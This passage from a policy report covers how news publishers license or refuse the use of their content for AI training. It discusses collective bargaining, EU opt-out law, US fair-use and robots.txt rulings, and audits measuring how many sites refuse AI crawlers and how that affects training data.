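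DPCMO has interim agreements with search engines, including Google and Bing, for the snippets they show, although it still disagrees with Google about the price. It also licensed ProRata, a small AI company that shares half its advertising revenue with the publishers whose work it uses. OpenAI would not negotiate. *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (Rønde, 2026) reports that the culture minister appointed a mediator in February 2025, but that OpenAI refused to take part. DPCMO said in July 2025 that it was suing, according to *Danish publishers sue OpenAI after failing to strike rights deal* (Kroet, 2025), and it announced the court case in February 2026.

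By the spring of 2026, according to the Reuters Institute, no Danish news organisation had signed with OpenAI, so the group had solved the free-rider problem but had not made OpenAI pay. Rønde says that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on Danish articles, so refusing a licence now cannot keep those articles out of that training. OpenAI also loses little business if ChatGPT answers Danish questions slightly worse. Search engines had more reason to sign, because they show Danish articles to Danish readers every day and EU law gives publishers a specific right over that use.

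### Coalitions that leave the selling to their members

The BBC, Financial Times, Guardian, Telegraph and Sky News founded SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, in February 2026. *UK news giants form 'NATO for news' group to control AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the chief executive of the Financial Times had called for a "NATO for news". SPUR aims to shape the technical and commercial conditions under which publishers control and monitor AI companies' use of their work, according to the SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions*. The NATO comparison overstates the members' commitment to one another, because each decides for itself whether to license and none promises to refuse a deal that another has refused.

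SPUR grew from 36 members in June to more than 80 in October, when the Times and The Economist joined. It has also issued a standard for AI agents to report how they use and cite articles, according to Entangled Text's *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights* (2026). If developers adopted it, publishers would know more about what they were selling, and pay-per-use schemes would depend less on each buyer's own way of counting. SPUR has not yet announced that any leading developer will use the standard.

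The RSL Collective had about 1,500 media members by spring 2026, but its joint licence for AI companies was not yet active, according to the Reuters Institute.

In April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, asked Common Crawl to honour the opt-outs of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, and to remove their pages from its archives, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Common Crawl's archives are free, so none of the 20 gives up income by joining the refusal, and none can gain by dropping out.

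### What competition law allows

Any publisher may refuse a licence on its own, but competing publishers who agree to refuse until a developer meets their price risk breaking US antitrust law. Public Knowledge's *Is the JCPA Coming Back?* explains that the law normally prohibits competitors from colluding on prices and other terms.

Selling together is easier to defend. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Generative AI Training* (2025) notes that courts have found nothing inherently anticompetitive in collective licences, provided there are safeguards, such as letting buyers get a licence directly from each copyright owner. But that safeguard leaves each owner tempted to sell separately. In the example above, the three newspapers could lawfully offer their joint licence for $18 million, and the AI company could still offer one of them $10 million for a separate licence.

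The Copyright Office asked the Justice Department for guidance, including on whether an exemption would help. The department and the Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their old guidance on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for views on new guidance, including on joint licensing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a proposed US law, would go further by letting news organisations bargain and withhold their content collectively, as the American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteurs Report AAI 27th Annual Policy Conference* (2026) describes. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. An exemption from antitrust law would give publishers the kind of pricing power that the law exists to prevent, and a small AI company could find the joint price harder to pay than Google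 would. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Morton, 2025) proposes a narrower version, with limited collective bargaining as one of the remedies in a case against Google.

A law that obliges the buyer to negotiate makes a boycott unnecessary. Australia's code requires platforms designated by the government to bargain with news businesses. If the talks fail, an arbitrator chooses between the two sides' final offers. The code has influenced several other countries, according to ICLE, a law and economics think tank. Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. An AI company could likewise drop any source it doesn't need. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expects developers to drop content rather than negotiate over it, according to The European.

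A statutory licence would let developers use everything at a rate set by the state. Brookings reports that a study for the European Parliament favours this approach, while the Copyright Office opposes it because fixed rates and terms can "set practices in stone". A statutory licence would pay many small publishers that nobody negotiates with, but it would also take away the right to refuse, which matters most to artists who do not want to sell. Brookings prefers a version that lets publishers opt out and make their own deals.

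### Who has a deal

Counts of deals between AI companies and publishers differ. The Tow Center at Columbia University had confirmed 100 by February 2025, covering about 704 news brands, according to Brown's *Platforms and Publishers*. By June 2026 its total was 146, compared with 23 lawsuits, according to Reuters Institute's *A. G. Sulzberger on why publishers should fight AI companies (and how)*. Reporters Without Borders found 230 public agreements between 2023 and May 2026, according to CEPIC's *Interesting posts in October 2026* (2026). *Journalism as Data* (2026) notes that the terms are often secret, so a count may give a small trial the same weight as a large contract.

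Reported prices vary widely. Tobitt lists a deal worth up to $50 million a year between Meta and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, and reported figures of about $5 million and $3 million a year for OpenAI's two Indian partners. Sulzberger estimates that AI companies' payments for content are less than half a percent of private AI investment in the United States. He has an interest in making the figure look small, but the reported deals are consistent with it.

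More than 70 percent of the agreements that Reporters Without Borders counted are with English-language media. Local newspapers, indigenous media and small publishers in other languages are almost absent from the licensing market, according to Brookings, and Sulzberger says that many smaller organisations have received no offer at all. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent Australian publisher Man of Many, warns in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) against treating News Corp's deal with OpenAI as a guide to what others can expect. Among those left out, more than 30 American local newspaper companies, which own 400 titles, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft together.

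These counts cover news organisations, so they miss most of the people who publish on the web. Reddit's users wrote the posts that it licenses, but Reddit negotiated the deals and receives the money. Patreon, where creators sell memberships to their followers, instead blocks known training crawlers across its whole platform and admits search crawlers, according to *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026). Its creators do not have to negotiate or edit a file, but they are not paid for training either.

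## When the law makes a refusal binding

A publisher that refuses a licence has little bargaining power if developers may lawfully copy its pages anyway. In the European Union, a refusal in the right form can make copying for AI training unlawful. American law has no such opt-out, and courts decide afterwards whether the copying was fair use.

### How the European opt-out works

Copyright covers the copies of pages that a developer stores for training, so the developer needs either the rightsholder's permission or a legal exception. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive provides an exception for text and data mining, meaning any automated analysis of digital text or data that produces information such as patterns. For a page on the open web, the exception depends on the answers to these questions:

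1. Did the developer have lawful access to the page? If not, the exception does not apply.
2. Had the rightsholder expressly reserved the right to mine it? W3C's *EU act extracts* gives the directive's wording, under which the rightsholder must do this "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". If the rightsholder has done so, the developer needs a licence.
3. Is the developer keeping the copy only for as long as the mining requires?

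A refusal that a newspaper adds in 2026 doesn't make a 2024 copy of its articles unlawful. Lawyers can still argue over whether a developer that made the copy to train one model may keep it to train the next.

Under Article 3 of the directive, the refusal also doesn't bind universities and other research organisations that mine works for scientific research.

### Can a sentence in English be machine-readable?

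In the main German case on the opt-out, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit whose dataset lists links to 5.85 billion pictures with their captions, over a single photograph. LAION had downloaded it from a stock agency's website to check that its caption matched. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs.

The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 because it accepted that LAION was doing scientific research. It also suggested that a ban written in plain English might count as machine-readable, since software can now understand such sentences. Hamburg's higher court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but held that Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably recognise such a sentence in 2021, when LAION made its copy. A similar sentence might therefore count for a copy made today, but robots.txt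 is much safer.

Germany's highest civil court heard the LAION case in September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). It will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Even if LAION wins as a research body, companies that train on its dataset will still need their own legal basis, because the dataset contains links and each company has to download the pictures itself.

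### The first generative AI case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on AI training. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, comes from a Hungarian company whose website about Lake Balaton has advertisements and no paywall. In 2023 the site reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at the lake, and a user later asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which the article had mentioned. Like Company relies on press publishers' separate EU right over online uses of their articles, and does not claim copyright in them.

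Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges but cannot bind them, delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. He considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He still answered them, concluding that Article 4 generally permits training unless the rightsholder has opted out, but he warned that some of his answers were only provisional (Szpunar, 2026).

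Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers is more relevant to the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) describes two ways in which a chatbot that retrieves an article could infringe the publisher's right. The chatbot could get around an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, to reach the article, or it could reuse the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, though anyone may repeat the facts. Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

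If the judges agree, a newspaper that blocks scrapers will have a legal claim against an AI company that evades the block, even if the chatbot's answer contains only facts. A newspaper that relies on robots.txt may not have this claim, because a crawler can ignore the file without getting around any barrier.

Google argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to this use. Szpunar disagreed because Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search. Yet he also wrote that his approach leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position". In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects that the possible effect on search undermines that position. A publisher that blocks Google may lose most of its readers, while Google can answer from another site.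 The objection is weaker for OpenAI, because publishers can block its crawlers without leaving Google's results.

Szpunar gave another opinion on 19 November, about a Belgian law that sets up negotiations between online services and press publishers. He accepts that a state may supervise such talks and make the services disclose the information needed to set a price. But he says publishers must remain able to refuse the use of their articles or to allow it for free, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press release No 168/26* (2026). If the judges agree, EU countries could help publishers negotiate with online services without forcing publishers to sell.

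### The AI Act and its code of practice

Under copyright law, publishers have to enforce their own refusals in court. The EU's AI Act lets a regulator act as well. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how the provider identifies and obeys opt-outs under Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive.

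A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet this duty. Signatories make two commitments on opt-outs (Open Future, 2026). They promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and to obey other suitable machine-readable signals if these come from international or European standards work or have general agreement after EU-level talks. If the IETF finishes its AI Preferences standard, signatories would probably have to obey it under the second commitment.

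OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Both still have the duty under the AI Act, but they must show another way that they comply. The European Commission has approved the code as an adequate way to show compliance, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

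The code's second commitment has had little effect so far, because the Commission has not finished its list of agreed signals. It began consulting on the list in December 2025 and plans to review it at least every two years, according to Boek9's *Consultatie EC over protocollen rechtenvoorbehoud op tekst-datamining onder AI-wet en GPAI-gedragscode*. Participants disagreed at the first workshop in June 2026, and the Commission delayed the second.

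That account of the workshops comes from *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a website run by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies. The post opposes the TDM Reservation Protocol and a second candidate that stores the refusal in a picture's metadata. It argues that metadata is easy to alter, is often stripped, and cannot reliably show who owns a work. Metadata does have these weaknesses, but it would let illustrators on hosting platforms attach a refusal to the picture itself.

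### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent would be €600 million, far more than any reported licence fee.

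The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has not announced any fine over an ignored opt-out, but it may have years to bring a case. Under a draft procedure, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to ten years in total (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

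Any person or company can now report a suspected breach to the office through a complaint tool, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A publisher would have good evidence for a complaint if its log showed GPTBot using OpenAI's own IP addresses to fetch pages the publisher had told it not to fetch. A fine would not compensate the publisher, which would still have to sue for damages.

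It is harder to prove that a developer trained a model on pages it got from an archive or a disguised scraper. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, including the domains they scraped most. That list may include a large newspaper but probably not a small blog.

### Fair use in the United States

American courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying without permission is fair use: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. Copying may still be fair use even if the copyright owner has refused permission.

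Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models in June 2025, in cases brought by book authors. Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use because the purpose was highly transformative. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model could flood the market with competing works. Other American judges do not have to follow these two lower-court rulings, which Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts with the EU's specific exception for text and data mining.

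Both judges rejected the argument that unpaid training harms authors by depriving them of licence fees. They considered it circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the law requires permission for training. If other courts disagreed, publishers could cite existing licensing deals as evidence of a market that unpaid training harms.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which received final court approval in July 2026, covered the pirated books, not web crawling. It paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books and did not license future training. The authors could seek that much because American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, without proof of loss, if the owner registered the work in time. Most bloggers and illustrators never register their work, so they would have to prove their losses.

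The first American appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, asked to license Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then trained its own search tool on material based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in a judgment. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that the headnotes are copyrightable and that ROSS's use was not fair use.

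The court called this an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and distinguished generative AI from ROSS's tool, which found existing judgments and wrote no new text. The ruling therefore helps a publisher most against a competitor that trains a similar product on the publisher's work, and leaves open whether training a chatbot on news articles is fair use. The trial judge had counted harm to a possible market for AI training data, but Alsup and Chhabria later rejected that kind of argument.

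Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for headnotes that closely follow a judge's words, but it would rarely apply to a feature article or a painting. The case also shows that courts can be slow to enforce a refusal. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS had closed by early 2021, years before the Third Circuit ruled.

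### Why ignoring robots.txt did not count as circumvention

Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, tried to make robots.txt enforceable under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing a "technological measure" that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Such claims appeal to publishers because fair use is generally no defence to circumvention. According to Courthouse News, Ziff Davis said that OpenAI's GPTBot became more active on some of its sites after the company disallowed the bot in robots.txt.

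Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed the claim in December 2025. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor must apply some information or process, such as a password, to get in. Stein found that a crawler can open the page simply by "impertinently disregarding the request" (quoted in Goldman, *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*). He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. He also held that disregarding the file's instructions is not circumvention.

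Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations about industry practice and about changes OpenAI had made to how GPTBot treats robots.txt. Stein (2025) refused in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* because the new allegations still didn't show that robots.txt controls access. Other judges could decide differently, but the technical standard for robots.txt supports his reading, because under it the rules are not a form of access authorisation. The ruling did not end Ziff Davis's lawsuit, which still includes claims that OpenAI infringed its copyright.

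### Evading a block or breaking the terms of service

Stein's reasoning suggests that a site has a better claim if it uses a real barrier, such as a paywall that requires a password or the Anubis program, which requires a computation. In 2007 a California court accepted that the CAPTCHA on Ticketmaster's website was probably an access control under the DMCA. A rule that only rejects crawlers named GPTBot is a weaker barrier because it is easy to evade.

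Reddit and Google are trying to use section 1201 against scraping companies. Reddit has sued Perplexity and several scraping companies, including SerpApi, alleging that the scrapers evaded Google's defences to reach Reddit's posts. A judge has let the case go ahead but has not found that anyone broke the law. Reddit's case is harder to make because the defences protected Google's pages, not Reddit's. Google brought its own suit against SerpApi over the same defences in December 2025.

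A publisher can also claim that a scraper broke its terms of service. Reddit relied mainly on this claim in its suit against Anthropic, because Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts. Reddit said that Anthropic's bots had visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic claimed to have stopped them.

Such claims face two obstacles. The first is that a contract requires agreement, and a crawler that opens a public page has not agreed to anything. In January 2024 a judge ruled that Meta's terms did not stop Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public data while logged out. The second is that federal copyright law can override a contract claim that amounts to a ban on copying. In May 2024 Alsup dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data partly for this reason. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself because copyright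 law already covers that complaint, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

A login page helps with the first obstacle, because every visitor has to accept the terms before reading. It does not remove the second.

### What the same refusal is worth in Europe and America

Suppose two newspapers use robots.txt to refuse AI training, and the second also has a paywall. An AI company copies articles from both without permission, bypassing the second's paywall. The table shows what each newspaper's legal position would be.

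| Use of the articles | Newspaper with only robots.txt | Newspaper that also has a paywall |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under EU law | It can sue for infringement, because the mining exception no longer applies, and can complain to the AI Office | It can do the same, and can also argue that the company had no lawful access |
| Chatbot answers, under EU law if the judges follow Szpunar | It must show that an answer recognisably reuses its writing | It can sue over the evasion, even if the answer gives only facts |
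| Training or chatbot answers, under US law | It can sue for copyright infringement, but the refusal itself adds little and the company can argue fair use | It can also sue for circumvention, and has a better contract claim if readers must accept its terms |

The first newspaper gains much more from its refusal in Europe than in America. The difference is smaller for the second newspaper, because its paywall may give it a legal claim in either place.

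A European newspaper may still be unable to use European copyright law if an AI company copied its work in the United States. In 2025, Getty Images dropped its claim in the United Kingdom over the training of Stable Diffusion because it could not show that the training had taken place there. The UK competition regulator has a rule on publishers' content, but it binds only Google.

Under the AI Act's introductory text, a company offering a model in the EU should respect opt-outs wherever it trained the model. Courts use such text to interpret the Act, but it does not create duties by itself, and no court has yet tested this passage. Until one does, a European newspaper may do better to complain to the AI Office than to sue at home if a company copied its articles in the United States.

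## How much training data refusals have removed

Even a legally binding refusal can remove very little from a training set. Owners may refuse AI crawlers on a large share of the web's text while developers keep using copies they already have. Dropping the refused text also may not make a developer's model worse. Researchers have counted refusals many times, but they have measured the effect on a model's abilities only in small experiments. Only the large AI companies know how much text they have stopped collecting.

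Suppose a newspaper published 20,000 articles a year from 2010 to 2023 and then refused every AI crawler. An audit would count all of its text as refused, but a developer that had already copied the articles would still have all 280,000. If the newspaper kept publishing at the same rate, and the developer obeyed the refusal and found no copies elsewhere, the developer would lack 60,000 newer articles by the end of 2026. Its next model might be less accurate about those three years, but mainly about events that no other outlet covered.

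### The baseline from 2024

Most discussion starts from *Consent in Crisis*, an audit by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) of 14,000 web domains that supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training datasets made from Common Crawl's archives. About 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The team gathered monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

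A domain counted as fully restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one crawler on the team's list from the whole site. The list covered Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The team then weighted each domain by the number of tokens it supplied, so a large newspaper counted for more than a small blog.

By April 2024, domains that were fully restricted in this sense supplied more than 5 percent of C4's text, up from about 1 percent in mid-2023. Among C4's largest and most actively maintained sources, the share was over 28 percent. Terms of service that prohibited crawling or AI use covered 45 percent of the whole dataset.

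These figures describe what site owners wanted in 2024, not text removed from C4. Common Crawl collected C4's pages in April 2019, and anyone who had already downloaded the dataset still had all of them. The totals also include every site that refused at least one crawler, so they are higher than the share for any single company. Among C4's largest sources, sites refusing OpenAI supplied 25.9 percent of the text, compared with 9.8 percent for sites refusing Google's AI crawler and 4.1 percent for those refusing Meta.

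The 45 percent figure is the least certain. Software classified the terms of service, and the paper's more detailed estimate is 43.2 percent, plus or minus about 15 points. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most crawlers don't take such terms into account.

### What later audits found

Three later audits counted sites instead of text. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covered the million most visited websites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), the newest and largest of the three, is based on a crawl of sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains.

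| Audit | Date | Sites | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | 60.0% refuse at least one AI crawler |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August and September 2025 | The thousand most visited sites | 25.2% refuse GPTBot |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August and September 2025 | The million most visited sites | 10.6% refuse GPTBot |
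| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) opt out of AI training |

Many of the sites that supply the most text refuse scraping, though few ordinary sites do, so the few percent of sites that refuse can make up a much larger share of a dataset's best sources.

The rush of news sites starting to refuse AI crawlers seems to have ended in 2024. The share of reputable sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to 50 percent four months later, then rose more slowly to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. The share refusing GPTBot was 52.8 percent in May 2024 and 52.5 percent a year later. Over that year, many publishers began refusing other companies' crawlers as well, and the share refusing ClaudeBot rose from 6.5 to 42.2 percent.

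Lawenda also found reason to think that most audits undercount opt-outs. For Slovakia, Lawenda could check the list of domains taken from Common Crawl against a random sample of all registered domains. The list missed about a third of the opt-outs, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler tend to disappear from the list. *Consent in Crisis* drew its domains from datasets built on Common Crawl's archives, so it probably missed some refusals in the same way.

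### Training with and without the refusing sites

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how refusals affect a model's performance by training otherwise identical models on different text. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational pages selected from Common Crawl. They then removed every site whose robots.txt refused any of about a dozen AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8 percent. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full dataset and another on the reduced dataset, each for 100 billion tokens. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4 percent of the text.

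| Training text | Average of ten general tests | MMLU (school and university subjects) | WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5 | 32.0 | 52.2 |
| Without refusing sites | 42.8 | 32.0 | 57.5 |
| Without refusing sites or news publishers | 42.6 | 31.8 | 55.2 |

The model trained without data from publishers that refused scraping did no worse overall. Its tiny lead comes entirely from one test, WinoGrande. Without it, the model trained on everything would lead 41.4 to 41.1, and both gaps are too small to mean much.

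The tests were also poorly suited to detecting a loss of knowledge, because the models were too small to have acquired some of the knowledge tested. Guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, where the models scored 32 percent, and 50 percent on WinoGrande. On a common-sense test with five possible answers, the first two models both scored about 20 percent, the same as guessing.

Fan and colleagues did find losses on narrower tests. The model trained without sites that refuse crawlers was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements written to mislead it. The researchers suggest that science and medical publishers, many of which refuse crawlers, supply a lot of the tables, and that news articles help a model reject false statements.

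The clearest loss was in medicine. The team took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, none from sites that refuse AI scraping, and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without text from medical publishers such as WebMD, BioMed Central and the JAMA Network. The medical text raised the model's score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding mathematics and science text instead raised the score on health and science claims to 45.6, so part of the gain may be chance.

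Removing all 1,158 news publishers from the training data did not make the model worse on political claims or on facts that change over time. The researchers think the model learned the same facts from republished articles and other sources.

A more important limit than the choice of tests is that this experiment doesn't measure the effect of having less training text. Each model in the table was trained on 100 billion tokens, and the dataset still held about 4.5 trillion after the refusing sites were removed, so neither model ran short. The comparison only tests whether the mixture of text got worse. Both versions of the dataset also lacked any page that Common Crawl's crawler had skipped because of a refusal, including most articles that newspapers published after refusing that crawler.

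### Apertus

A project led by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich has applied the same rule to much larger models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. In January 2025, the team fetched the robots.txt files of the million English and the million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a site refused an AI crawler on the team's list, the team deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. The team treated sites without a reachable file as open. The filtering removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the non-English text.

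| Model | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 63.4 |
| Apertus 70B | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 75.9 |

The smaller Apertus nearly matches Meta's model of the same size, but the larger one is more than ten points behind. The missing pages probably don't explain that gap, since both Apertus models were trained on the same filtered text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) too low. They also used a training method that discourages memorising, and about 40 percent of their training text was in languages other than English. They did not train a comparison model on unfiltered text, so the effect of the refusals on the scores is unknown.

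The Apertus team's rule is also stricter than anything the large AI companies have promised, because it treated a refusal of one crawler as a refusal of all. Sites that refused GPTBot supplied 83 percent of the English text the team reports removing, sites that refused Google-Extended supplied 53 percent, and sites that refused Meta's crawler supplied 17 percent. At those proportions, Meta could have obeyed every refusal of its own crawler and lost little more than 1 percent of its English text.

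### Would a frontier model lose more?

Losing the refusing sites may matter more to larger models, which retain more of their training text, including facts that appear only a few times. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles. Their own 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 percent when the articles were in its training text and 27.5 percent when the refusing sites were removed, against 25 percent for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8 percent. Some of the questions may be easy to answer without the article, but the contrast suggests that Fan's model is too small to show what a leading model gains from a newspaper. A company that already trains on nearly all the good text it can find would also have no similar text to replace the missing 8 percent.

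However, a large developer can also buy text, use what its customers type and pay experts to write more. Some valuable skills also depend less and less on web pages. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores, which doesn't require anybody's articles. The Apertus team notes that most competing models had extra training of this kind, and that it is known to improve mathematics and programming.

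Refusals at their January 2025 level have probably reduced the general ability of leading models only slightly. A real gap is more likely in medicine and recent news, because the best sources there are few and often refuse. But this judgement is based on small models, and no public experiment has tested it at the scale of a current frontier model.

### Who withdraws, and how that tilts the data

Even if the total loss is small, it varies by type of site. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* found that, in its 2025 sample of the 500 largest news sites, a little under 60 percent blocked AI scrapers, compared with less than 10 percent of top retailers.

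Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites, and that popularity alone did not explain the gap. But when they tested server blocking by visiting under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites blocked them. The two groups may therefore differ less in what a crawler can fetch than in what they write in robots.txt.

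Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at political balance. Among the news outlets they checked, 58.0 percent of those rated politically neutral refused GPTBot, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. They then compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu comes. The share of text from outlets rated highly factual fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. The share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. (Their discussion section mentions much larger rises, which do not fit these results.)

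The researchers don't claim that refusals caused the shift, and they use "partisan" in an unusual sense, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to a site on Twitter. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning group include "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency, and "student" with "Yale". Those most typical of the right-leaning group include "Jesus" with "God". Much of this text may come from universities and churches, and more of it would not make a model more extreme in the way that more propaganda might. The study also found no fall in educational quality. The proportion of FineWeb good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

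The Apertus figures show that English has lost a larger share of its training data than other languages. Most of the loss outside English was in widely used European languages. Lawenda attributes most of the gap between the Czech and Slovak rates and the German rate to differences in which web platforms are popular in each country.

Training data is likely to become more skewed towards older text, even if datasets don't shrink, because a refusal mainly keeps out what the publisher writes afterwards. *Infini-News* (2026), which indexes 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, warns that its data from late 2023 onwards may underrepresent outlets that refuse Common Crawl's crawler, though it has not tested outlet by outlet whether refusals are the cause.

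### How refused text still reaches developers

Old snapshots are the largest measured route by which refused text still reaches training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from pages that sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. All of that text remains in use unless a developer removes it retroactively, as the Apertus team did.

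Common Crawl also still makes new copies of many sites that refuse AI companies by name. Among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, Lawenda found that only 18 percent in Hungary and 53 percent in Poland also refused CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The rest refused AI companies directly but still allowed those companies' main data supplier to copy their pages.

A publisher's refusal also doesn't cover copies of its articles on other websites. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article. These made up 0.354 percent of the full dataset and 0.267 percent of the dataset without the refusing sites. Some of the matches were on personal blogs that had copied whole articles.

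Hired scrapers, like the one that fetched a page for Microsoft's Copilot despite the publisher's refusal, may also supply training text. The evidence so far concerns their use in answering users' questions, and publishers can't tell from their logs whether the pages later go into training sets.

AI developers license some of the best text that publishers otherwise refuse them. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild and Le Monde admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse other AI crawlers by name. An audit that counts a site as restricted if it refuses any AI crawler would include all four, although OpenAI has not lost access to them.

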